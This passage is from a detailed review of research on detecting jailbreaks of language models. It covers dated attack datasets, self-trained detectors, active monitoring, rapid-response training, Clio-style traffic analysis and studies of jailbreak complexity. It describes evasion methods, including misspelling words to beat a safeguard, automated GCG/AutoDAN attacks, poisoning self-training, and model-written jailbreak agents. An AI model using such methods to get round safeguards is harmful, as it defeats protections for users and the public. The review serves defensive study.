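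The June version of the model was hardly better at resisting the jailbreaks, which succeeded 67.1% of the time. In November the rate fell to 10.3%, though the model still answered 41.6% of the plain questions. It even refused to add one and one when the question came inside an old jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard that reacts to the jailbreak text itself. This safeguard was easy to get around. Misspelling 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreak raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three jailbreaks from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any changes.

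### Building a dated set of attacks

JailbreaksOverTime contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. It is not a record of 3,900 real attacks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of templates from JailbreakChat, and roughly 900 more come from JailbreakHub. Only 54 come from actual conversations, which Piet and colleagues found in WildChat while collecting the harmless prompts. (WildTeaming, with much looser criteria, took thousands of prompts from the same collection.)

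The simulated part draws ten jailbreaks for each day from 76 templates, using a simple model of how people choose. Each simulated user is equally likely to be a novice or an experienced user who follows trends. Novices pick a template with probability proportional to its net votes, while experienced users pick with probability proportional to how fast it is gaining votes. Templates with negative values are never candidates.

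Suppose the site lists only two templates. The older one has 900 net votes and gains one a day, while the newer one has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice picks the older template 90% of the time, and an experienced user picks the newer one 90% of the time. Over many draws, each template makes up half of the sample. The mix of attacks changes as votes shift during the year.

After removing duplicates from the JailbreakHub prompts, Piet and colleagues had 2,674 supposed jailbreaks, and they judged only about a third of them to be universal. They discarded 1,036 as role-play stories written to get explicit content, each usable for only one purpose. These counts seem at odds with their belief that most jailbreaks in real use are universal. All the discarded stories came from the website FlowGPT, where people were evidently willing to write and share single-purpose jailbreaks.

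Most of the forum jailbreaks came without a harmful request, so the researchers added a different one to each from existing safety datasets. If they had reused requests, a detector could have learned to recognise those requests and ignore the jailbreaks. Even so, nearly every attack in the dataset contains an openly harmful request and most of the harmless prompts do not, so a detector could probably do fairly well just by noticing harmful requests.

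The WildChat prompts also needed checking, since some might be jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer each one. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and found the 54 jailbreaks, about one in every 365 WildChat prompts. They seem to have kept the other flagged prompts as harmless examples, so "harmless" here means only that a prompt contains no jailbreak. Any jailbreak that failed on Mistral would also have stayed among the harmless examples.

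### How quickly a fixed detector ages

The researchers built the detector by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to label prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. It reads only the user's prompt, so it can block an attack before the main model replies. When they trained it on the first month's data and never updated it, the share of jailbreaks it missed (its false negative rate) rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

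This decline is real but gradual, and the detector still caught most attacks in December. Its confidence when classifying jailbreaks also fell slowly and did not drop suddenly when a new template became popular.

Some of the decline may come from how Piet and colleagues dated templates. They counted a template as new on the day it received the most net votes, even if it had been on JailbreakChat for months. According to Shen and colleagues, the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the templates that entered the dataset later in the year were old ones whose popularity peaked late, and a developer who had copied the site's list in June would already have had them. The measured drift therefore combines new wording with changes in popularity, and the published results don't separate the two.

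A detector can also stop working even if the attacks stay the same. Some safety classifiers take embeddings from another model as input, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that even minimal updates to that model can break these classifiers without any obvious sign. It recommends retraining the classifier after every update and not relying on its confidence scores alone to detect failures.

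### Retraining on the detector's own labels

To keep a detector current, Piet and colleagues tried self-training, which uses the detector's own labels to retrain it. Each week, the detector labels the new prompts, the researchers add them to all the earlier data as if the labels were correct, and they train a new detector for the following week. People label only the first month's prompts, because having them label every week's would be far too expensive for a busy service.

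Training each new detector on the previous one's labels can work if attacks change slowly. A new jailbreak often shares phrases with older ones, so the current detector may still label it correctly, even if its confidence is lower than usual. The next detector learns the new wording from that example, which prepares it for the next small change.

Self-training raised the average true positive rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with human labels gave the same 99.7%. In the last month of the data, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained one still caught 99.7% even when it was retrained only monthly.

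However, it worked this well only under favourable conditions. The table below gives true positive rates at a looser false positive rate of 1%, which allows a comparison of all the variations.

| Detector and training | No retraining | Retraining on its own labels | Retraining on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month of initial data, weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week of initial data, weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
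| Llama 3B, one week of initial data, monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week of initial data, every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3B with only its final layer trained, one month, weekly | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| TinyLlama, one month, weekly | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

With only one week of human labels, self-training made the detector slightly worse than not updating it. Self-training did raise the true positive rate from 95.5% to 97.3% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, but the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The version updated with human labels reached a true positive rate of 99.8% from the same start, so the problem was the quality of the labels. A detector trained on too little data mislabels more examples, and the next detector learns to repeat those mistakes when it is trained on them.

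Longer gaps between updates also made the detector worse, because it had to label prompts that were less like its training data. Piet and colleagues also tried to save money by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about. Using the most uncertain half of each week's data cut the true positive rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, just below the 98.0% of a detector with no updates. These prompts are the most informative if a person labels them, but they are also the ones the detector is most likely to mislabel.

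### Repeated templates and unsuspecting attackers

The 99.7% figure is probably too optimistic for real traffic. The sampling drew 74 of the 76 JailbreakChat templates, and these account for about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, or about 40 uses each on average. Once a template is in the training data, later uses are easy to recognise because only the payload differs. The score therefore mostly measures how well the detector recognises templates it has already been trained on. A harder test would count only the first appearance of each template, which is when a provider most needs a warning.

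The simulated popularity is also too smooth. The dataset has the same number of JailbreakChat attacks every day, but a template that goes viral could bring thousands of copies in a weekend. Votes don't show how often people used a jailbreak, and a privately shared template might never have received any.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. Real attackers can see when a prompt fails and change it, and the misspelling experiment in *Do Anything Now* suggests that crude changes can work. Attackers could also exploit self-training by submitting many prompts that the detector wrongly accepts, so that the next version learns to treat such prompts as harmless. The researchers say that self-training did not poison their detector in this way because the drift was slow, but nobody in their dataset was trying to poison it.

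Finally, all the data is from 2023 and consists of single messages. It includes no gradual manipulation and none of the injections that browser agents encountered on web pages in 2026. The results are good evidence that detectors need updates, but they don't show how often a developer should update one today.

### Finding jailbreaks by their effects

Self-training fails when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring for this case. It tests what a suspicious prompt does, largely ignoring its wording, and needs no labelled jailbreaks for training.

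1. The program checks the model's reply with OpenAI's moderation tool and continues only if the tool flags it as harmful. This removes most ordinary conversations at little cost.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the prompt into a template and a payload, and puts a placeholder where the payload was. In a test on known jailbreaks, it did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The program inserts ten other payloads into the template, one at a time, and sends the results to Mistral-7B. Each payload asks for a different type of harm. The researchers chose requests that Mistral normally refuses but answers when they are combined with a well-known jailbreak.
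4. The moderation tool checks the ten replies, and the program counts how many different types of harm it finds. If there are at least five, the program labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm matters because a model sometimes ignores the new payload and repeats its original answer. Suppose the bookshop assistant must also keep customers' addresses, staff wages and wholesale prices secret. A customer has used the retired critic story to learn who the murderer is, and the program now uses the same story to ask for the other secrets. If the assistant reveals them all, the story is a universal jailbreak. If it names the murderer each time, every reply breaks the same rule, so the story works for only one purpose. If it refuses, the story did not cause the original answer.

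Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, at a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the false negative rate, 4.1%, as the true positive rate.) Active monitoring caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because its first step discards any that didn't produce a harmful reply. A failed attempt is less urgent, but it can be an early sign of a technique someone is trying to perfect.

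Some successful attacks got through because they worked for only one payload or did not work reliably. A few templates were so long that they filled Mistral's context window, and it wrote little or nothing in reply. Some of the false alarms were blunt harmful requests that Mistral answered without any jailbreak, and the rest were innocent prompts. In one, a user asked for a shortened profile of an "amateur shark wrestler", and the moderation tool flagged the result.

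The researchers tested the two methods on kinds of attack that don't appear in JailbreaksOverTime. They generated 1,200 prompts with GCG and 1,600 with AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply. GCG's output often looks like gibberish. About three quarters of each set produced harmful replies, and the table shows the share of these successful attacks that each method detected.

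| Unseen attack | Active monitoring | Self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

The self-trained detector, which had looked almost perfect, missed most of these attacks. Active monitoring did far better, but it still missed about half of the AutoDAN prompts. Piet and colleagues attribute these misses to the second step, where GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating the template from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

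This experiment is good evidence that active monitoring can recognise an unfamiliar attack. But the attacks came from programs that most users don't have the skill to run, so the experiment doesn't show whether monitoring also works on new tactics that people invent. Active monitoring also depends on the test model. A provider that used Mistral to check attacks on a much stronger model could miss a jailbreak that works only on the stronger one.

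### What the false alarms cost

Active monitoring could run alongside the detector and flag jailbreaks that the detector misses. Piet and colleagues found that 57% of the jailbreaks missed by the self-trained detector had produced harmful replies, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Treating everything that active monitoring flagged as a jailbreak raised the true positive rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

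This trade-off looks fair in the dataset, where about one prompt in six is a jailbreak, but not when jailbreaks are rare. The next table extends the earlier example of 1,000 attacks in a million to all the methods. It also includes PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta that Piet and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
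|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 95.8% | 0.1% | 958 | 999 | 49% |
| Self-trained detector, strict setting | 99.7% | 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| Self-trained detector, loose setting | 99.8% | 1% | 998 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Loose setting plus active monitoring | 99.9% | 1.1% | 999 | 10,989 | 8% |
| PromptGuard | 86.9% | 1% | 869 | 9,990 | 8% |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches one more jailbreak and adds 8,991 false alarms. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 150 hours. Adding active monitoring catches one further jailbreak and adds another 999 false alarms, which would take nearly 17 hours to review.

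That might be worthwhile if the extra jailbreak uses a technique nobody has seen before, since finding it early could help stop thousands of later attacks, but it would make no sense for another copy of a familiar template. The researchers therefore suggest using active monitoring to bring possible new threats to human analysts, who can add confirmed examples to the detector's training data. They don't recommend automatically retraining the detector on everything the monitoring flags.

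### Training on variants of a few attacks

When analysts confirm a new jailbreak, they may have only one or two examples to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how to turn a few examples into an effective defence. They argue that developers are unlikely to build a model that resists every jailbreak, and should therefore prepare to notice new ones and block them quickly.

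The researchers asked a language model to imitate an observed jailbreak with different harmful requests, a method they call proliferation. The model first summarised how the original worked and then wrote a variant. The researchers collected 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy and used these variants, along with harmless WildChat prompts, to train or adjust five kinds of defence.

The test covered six strategies, including one that hides the request in a cipher and Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack. The researchers also made an altered version of each strategy that the defences had not seen, to imitate an attacker who adapts. For the cipher attack, the defences saw a Caesar cipher or character codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

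Further training of an input classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions. Most of the improvement came from the variants produced by proliferation. With one example per strategy, the average success rate over both sets of attacks was about 12% without proliferation and 1.3% with the full number of proliferation attempts. A defence that used a language model to write text-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind but was much weaker against the altered ones, as one would expect, because a rule that looks for particular wording fails when the wording changes.

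The classifier refused only slightly more harmless WildChat prompts than before. But it had trained on other WildChat prompts, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that learning what those prompts are like may partly explain the result. It might refuse more harmless prompts on another service. Programs generated the attacks, so the experiment also doesn't show how well proliferation imitates jailbreaks that people write.

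Rapid response depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, which is the problem active monitoring is meant to solve. It also allows a few attacks to succeed before the fix arrives. That may be acceptable when the harm is small or requires a long series of conversations, but Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

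### Automating the whole cycle

Later systems are designed to link the discovery of new attacks to retraining. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector that measures how far each prompt lies from known prompts. If a prompt is unusual enough, the system uses it to update the detector. This method can miss harmful prompts that don't look unusual.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a comparison of AdaptiveGuard with the paper's own system on six new threats. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two of the threats, which were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. On the other four, it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing system, but the reason for the failure is plausible.

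Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look at a series of attacks instead of judging each prompt alone. Their program, Persist-3, asks whether any known attack method could explain the recent prompts. For each method k, it measures how far a new prompt x lies from typical examples of that method, using the internal values that the attacked model computes when it reads the prompt. It then compares this distance with the distances of n stored examples:

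p_k(x) = (1 + number of stored examples at least as far away as x) / (n + 1)

A small value means that the prompt would be unusual for that method. If there are 99 stored examples and four are at least as far away, the value is 5/100, or 0.05. The program converts each value to −log p, so that more unusual prompts give larger numbers, and averages it over the last ten prompts. It does this for every known method and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. If this average is above a threshold three times in a row, the program raises an alarm.

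Because the program looks for the best match, a switch from one known method to another should not normally cause a lasting alarm. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 64.8%, but old prompts can keep influencing it long after the attacker has changed methods. Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of originally successful attacks caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. The theory assumes that the prompts are attacks and come from one method at a time. A provider's traffic mixes prompts from thousands of people, so someone would first have to separate out the suspicious ones, perhaps by account.

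The system that Ming and colleagues describe has been in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, since April 2026. It updates a small detector that screens traffic for Sangfor's customers. To find new kinds of harmful content, it looks for conversations that differ from the training data and groups them by similarity. Staff review a group once it has at least 30 conversations. They mostly learn about new jailbreak techniques from other sources, including customer reports, red-teaming and security forums, because the company considers automatic detection of them unreliable.

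Once staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. The program keeps the prompts that are hard for the current detector and a smaller share of the easy ones. It then trains a new detector, which it releases only if the detector does well on the new threat without getting much worse on earlier ones.

The harmless half is meant to prevent over-refusal, as in WildJailbreak. Before the update for role-play attacks, Sangfor's detector caught 97.4% of the harmful examples in the test set, but it also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful examples and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones, so the update mostly helped people who wanted to use role play for acceptable purposes. A false positive rate of 1.7% would still be high for ordinary traffic, though the harmless examples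 in this test were probably harder to classify than average.

According to the company's own figures, an update takes 16 to 24 hours and needs about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little available training text because the models that write the examples were also weak in that language.

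Sangfor could start the updates automatically, but it keeps a person at the beginning of the process so that attackers can't easily feed false examples into the training data. Self-training has no such check. Sangfor's customers rarely send longer conversations through the system, so it handles only single requests or exchanges and would miss an attack that builds up over several turns.

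## Two million conversations: are users' jailbreaks becoming more complex?

Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations in more than two million chat logs and found hardly any difference in complexity. They concluded that the limits of human ingenuity keep users' attacks simple, and they question whether attackers will keep improving, as companies that keep updating their detectors expect. The measurements are useful, but they don't support such a strong conclusion, because most of the "jailbreaks" in the study are conversations with toxic language, and the complexity of a text is a poor measure of how clever or new the idea behind it is.

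### How the study identifies jailbreaks

Creo and colleagues combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,000,000) and WildChat (990,372) supplied almost 90% of them. Another 90,665 came from ShareGPT, a discontinued website that encouraged people to share their wildest ChatGPT conversations. OASST2, a crowdsourced collection, supplied 65,143. The other two collections, with 72,050 and 6,399 conversations, came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

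The researchers sorted the conversations by toxicity, scored from 0 to 1. They used OpenAI's moderation scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and a free classifier called Detoxify for most of the rest. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's text and the assistant's text both scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text did. They found 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks, together about 5% of all conversations. Piet and colleagues, using a stricter definition, found a far smaller share in WildChat.

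All other conversations count as normal, even those in which a harmless-looking message gets a toxic reply. That conflicts with the researchers' definition of a jailbreak, which depends only on whether the model produced harmful content.

The rule gives odd results in the bookshop. If a customer swears at the assistant about a late delivery and gets a polite apology, the rule counts this as an attempted jailbreak. If a customer asks for help with an explicit love scene and gets it, the rule counts this as a successful one. But it counts the conversation in which the supposed editor politely talks the assistant into revealing the murderer as normal.

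For the detailed analysis, Creo and colleagues tried to draw 10,000 conversations of each type from each collection. Some groups were too small, so they ended up with 103,981 conversations instead of 180,000. Stratified sampling gives rare types enough examples for a comparison. But the flagged conversations probably came mainly from the two largest collections, while normal ones were plentiful in nearly every collection, so the comparison between types is partly a comparison between collections.

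### What the complexity measures show

Researchers don't agree on a single measure of complexity, so Creo and colleagues used twelve. The simplest is length. Another, vocabulary diversity, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The question "Who killed the man who killed the butler?" has five different words out of eight, a ratio of about 0.63. Compressibility is how much a program can shorten a text by storing repeated sequences once, so repetitive text counts as less complex.

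To measure predictability, the researchers had a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, estimate the probability p of each token from the text before it. Each token's score is −log p, which is higher for more surprising tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 scores 4.6. Other measures cover reading difficulty, how well successive messages fit together, and how many people and things a reader has to keep in mind.

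The researchers compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which pairs every item in one group with every item in the other. Delta is the share of pairs in which the first group's item is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Suppose three jailbreak messages have 10, 40 and 60 words, and three normal messages have 20, 30 and 50. The jailbreak is longer in five of the nine pairs and shorter in four, so delta is (5 − 4)/9, or about 0.11. Delta ranges from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Delta is more informative than a significance test here because, with over 250,000 user messages, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

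Comparing the three types of conversation in pairs on twelve measures gave 36 deltas, with an average of 0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.085, so most of the differences were small. Only three exceeded 0.15 in size, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Users' messages in successful jailbreaks were longer (0.20), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and were more repetitive by the compression measure (−0.16). A delta of 0.20 means that a jailbreak message is longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. The difference in length may largely explain the other two, since longer texts tend to repeat more words.

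This negative result is useful for designing filters. Long or strangely worded messages do not reliably indicate the conversations that the study calls jailbreaks.

The two DEF CON events differed more than any other pair of collections, with a delta of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for compression. Because both events drew on the same community, Creo and colleagues take this as further evidence that specialists do not write more complex text than other users. The differences may instead reflect different tasks at the two events. The researchers also checked samples from the specialist collections by hand and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts, so these collections provide little evidence about how specialists attack.

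### Why toxicity is a poor sign of a jailbreak

Detoxify's developers trained it to moderate online comments. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one version of the classifier, annotators marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, and swear words are likely to trigger the classifier whatever the writer's tone or intent. A courteous request for help with fraud contains neither rudeness nor swearing. Detoxify's multilingual version also covers only seven languages, which don't include Chinese, the second most common language in WildChat.

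Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured how often such tools miss real jailbreaks. They labelled 10,166 opening messages from a public demo of Vicuna and found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, which they defined as deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.5% of the jailbreaks, and a model trained on comments from Jigsaw, the source of Detoxify's training data, flagged 4.7%.

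These figures give a rough idea of what a toxicity rule would select. Among 10,000 similar messages, about 710 would be toxic, including 175 jailbreaks. At the rates that Lin and colleagues report, OpenAI's tool would flag about 100 messages, of which only 18 or so would be jailbreaks. A toxicity rule based on the tool would treat the other 157 jailbreaks as normal. The tool might do better on whole conversations, which contain more text, but most of what it flagged would probably still not be jailbreaks.

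Much of what a classifier flags would be sexual. In *WildChat*, sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, and some of these come from people writing explicit fiction about consenting adults. The choice of classifier also matters a great deal, since Detoxify and OpenAI's tool both flagged only about a third of the user messages that at least one of them flagged.

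The missed jailbreaks are too few to noticeably change the normal group. But the other two groups contain mostly insults and erotica, so the near-zero differences mainly show that rude and sexual messages resemble other messages in length and vocabulary, which is not very surprising.

### Does simple text mean limited ingenuity?

Even with perfect labels, the measures would not detect a new idea. The first person to tell a chatbot that everyone affected had consented may have used a short, ordinary sentence. But misspelling a tenth of the words in an old jailbreak makes it much less predictable, though the misspelling is the only new idea. A prompt's text also doesn't show how much work went into it. The people behind some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues followed worked on jailbreaks for months, and such work may produce a short prompt.

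Many users don't write their own jailbreaks. *WildChat* reports that its seven most common jailbreak templates, all copied from the internet, appeared 9,845 times. One of them appeared 3,903 times, sent by only 211 users. So the complexity of these messages depends on the few people who wrote the templates.

Users may also keep their jailbreaks simple because simple ones work. Five of the seven templates got a toxic reply more than 60% of the time. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of its survey participants had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot, commonly to test its limits, to entertain themselves or to get information it had refused to give. People with these motives have little reason to invent an elaborate attack if they can copy one that works.

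Cliff's delta is also poor at revealing a few exceptional attacks, which might be the ones a developer needs to find. If 1% of jailbreaks were more complex than every normal conversation and the rest were no different, delta would be just 0.01.

Creo and colleagues also looked for extreme cases by testing whether any of the measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extremely high values are rare but much more common than in most other distributions. None did, and they take this as a sign that jailbreak complexity has a natural limit. But the distributions they used for comparison, the exponential and the lognormal, have no upper limit either. The result suggests that extremely complex messages are rare in these logs, but it doesn't suggest that people are unable to write them.

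### One collection and thirteen months

The claim that attacks are not escalating rests on WildChat alone, because the other collections either have no dates or come from short periods. The version that Creo and colleagues used ends in April 2024, so it includes no conversations with later reasoning models and none of the new combinations of prompt injections that a browser agent encountered in 2026.

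Within that period, the average monthly change in users' messages had a delta of −0.04 for toxicity and −0.025 for complexity. The June 2023 fall in the toxicity of the assistant's replies had a delta of −0.217. The only notable later change was a slight rise in the last month (0.125), which Creo and colleagues also attribute to a model update.

*WildChat* had already reported the fall and linked it to an OpenAI update on June 27. That update could have affected only the last four days of June, so it fits a fall between June and July better than one within June. The GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October because the project had suspended it to save money, so some of the initial change may come from which model was available. But replies stayed less toxic after GPT-4 returned, so the updates are still the more likely explanation for most of the fall.

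It is less clear that the models became harder to jailbreak. A model that stops using crude language but still explains how to commit fraud would get a lower toxicity score without being any safer. A better test is to replay the same jailbreaks on each version. When Shen and colleagues did this, the June version of GPT-3.5 did hardly any better than the March one.

### What later evidence shows

Creo and colleagues expect defences to outpace ordinary users, and tests of newer models partly support them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that jailbreaking the models with the strongest safeguards takes longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of harmful request. The expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports an increase from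 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Many users would presumably give up long before 7 hours. But the institute's experts still found weaknesses in every system they tested, so attacks became more difficult as defences became stronger. At least among experts, that looks much more like the arms race that Creo and colleagues dispute.

An expert's discovery can then reach people who could never have made it themselves. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's prompt-injection defences and can see the attacks made against them. Players tended to reuse the texts that had beaten them. In 23.2% of the successful attacks in the sample, the attacker used a text that had been used against them before they first used it. Real users don't normally see other people's attacks this way, but they can find them on forums.

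Creo and colleagues warn that academic research may be the only source of truly novel, complex jailbreaks, and that publishing one could upset the balance before developers respond. Copying from academic papers is a real risk, but they are not the only source of effective attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts and had a program recombine them. Some parts of the successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories.

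FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker using this program to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the likely cost above $14,000. Good defences can evidently stop many recombined attacks, but an attacker needs very little ingenuity against a weakly defended model.

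Persistence can also make up for a lack of ingenuity. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking models. Only about 2% of single attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. When they automated at least part of the attack, they succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% by hand. Automation may not have caused the difference, since people who write scripts are probably more skilled and determined. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible.

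Attackers can now have a model write their jailbreaks. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues had reasoning models conduct entire conversations aimed at jailbreaking other models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to include later work, reports an overall success rate of 97%. This was an experiment, so it doesn't show how often users do the same. But it removes the main reason to expect a limit on complexity, because an attack written by a model doesn't depend on the user's skill with language.

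The wording of such attacks may not stand out in a chat log. To identify automated sessions on Crucible, Mulla and colleagues trained a classifier that relied most on the number of requests, the range of network addresses and the regularity of the timing. The twelve complexity measures would not capture any of these features.

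## Clio: summarising a provider's traffic to find misuse, and testing its privacy

Most of the studies so far used public collections, but Anthropic can search the conversations people have with its own Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for doing this. Claude models summarise the conversations, a program groups the summaries, and analysts see a description of each group instead of people's messages. Anthropic compares Clio to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

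Clio has helped Anthropic find networks of abusive accounts. But its privacy protections can hide a new misuse technique while few people are using it. Researchers have also extracted private information from a copy of the system despite those protections.

### From a conversation to a cluster title

Suppose the bookshop assistant is now so busy that the shop runs its own copy of Clio. The customer who pretends to be the author's editor gives her name and her publisher's address, and asks about the plot over six messages.

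Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called "facets". A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, such as what the user wanted, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers a question in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. It might summarise the customer's conversation as "The user asked about later events in a novel, claiming to be its editor."

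Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers and groups the embeddings by k-means clustering. This method starts with k points as cluster centres. It assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic chooses k, which can be in the thousands, according to the size of the dataset. K-means has no category for conversations that fit nowhere, so the supposed editor's conversation must join some cluster. Suppose it joins 399 others in which customers asked how a novel ends.

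Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This one is large enough, so a bigger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it. It then writes a short name, perhaps "Ask how novels end", and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Another model rates the description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the cluster if the description contains private information. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy and on a map, which an analyst can colour by language, growth or level of concern.

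The shop now knows that 400 conversations were about endings, but not that one customer pretended to be an editor. Her pretext was lost because Clio grouped the conversations by what users wanted. If it had grouped them by how customers justified their requests, it would probably have put hers with those of people who falsely claimed to be proofreaders or publishers. A provider that wants to find new jailbreak tactics would therefore have to group conversations by tactic. Tamkin and colleagues mention prompting style as a possible facet, but their published results are mainly about users' tasks, their languages and how concerning the conversations were.

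Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a provider could afford to run Clio several times with different questions.

### Misuse that appears only across many accounts

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts to produce spam, and removed them.

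Another cluster contained sexual role play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure. Of the published cases, this most resembles a circulating jailbreak template. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single request of this kind, but it removed these because they were working together. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Several of these groups used formats that a text-matching search would have missed, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

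A suspicious cluster is only a reason to investigate, because forty students with the same homework would also produce very similar conversations. A few authorised employees read the flagged conversations before Anthropic acts, and the company says it does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects new kinds of misuse. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on conversations that used this ability. Before the US elections that year, a model picked out conversations with any connection to American politics, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. Tamkin and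 colleagues don't say how many accounts the company removed or which new harms it found in the computer-use conversations, so it is hard to tell how much Clio added to Anthropic's other monitoring.

Clio can also reveal mistakes by the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had also missed many translations of explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster about unrestricted fictional role play with sensitive themes.

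That last figure matters for jailbreak detection because role play is a common tactic. But it doesn't show how many users succeeded, since Claude may have refused. The comparison also treats Claude's scores as correct, so it can't reveal misuse that both Claude and the classifiers rate as harmless.

### How accurate are the clusters?

Tamkin and colleagues checked the summaries and clusters by hand, then tested the whole process on synthetic conversations. The table compares ordinary data with data about harmful subjects. In the first two rows, the data about harmful subjects came from real conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged.

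| Test | Ordinary data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate conversation summaries (200 conversations) | 93% | 98% |
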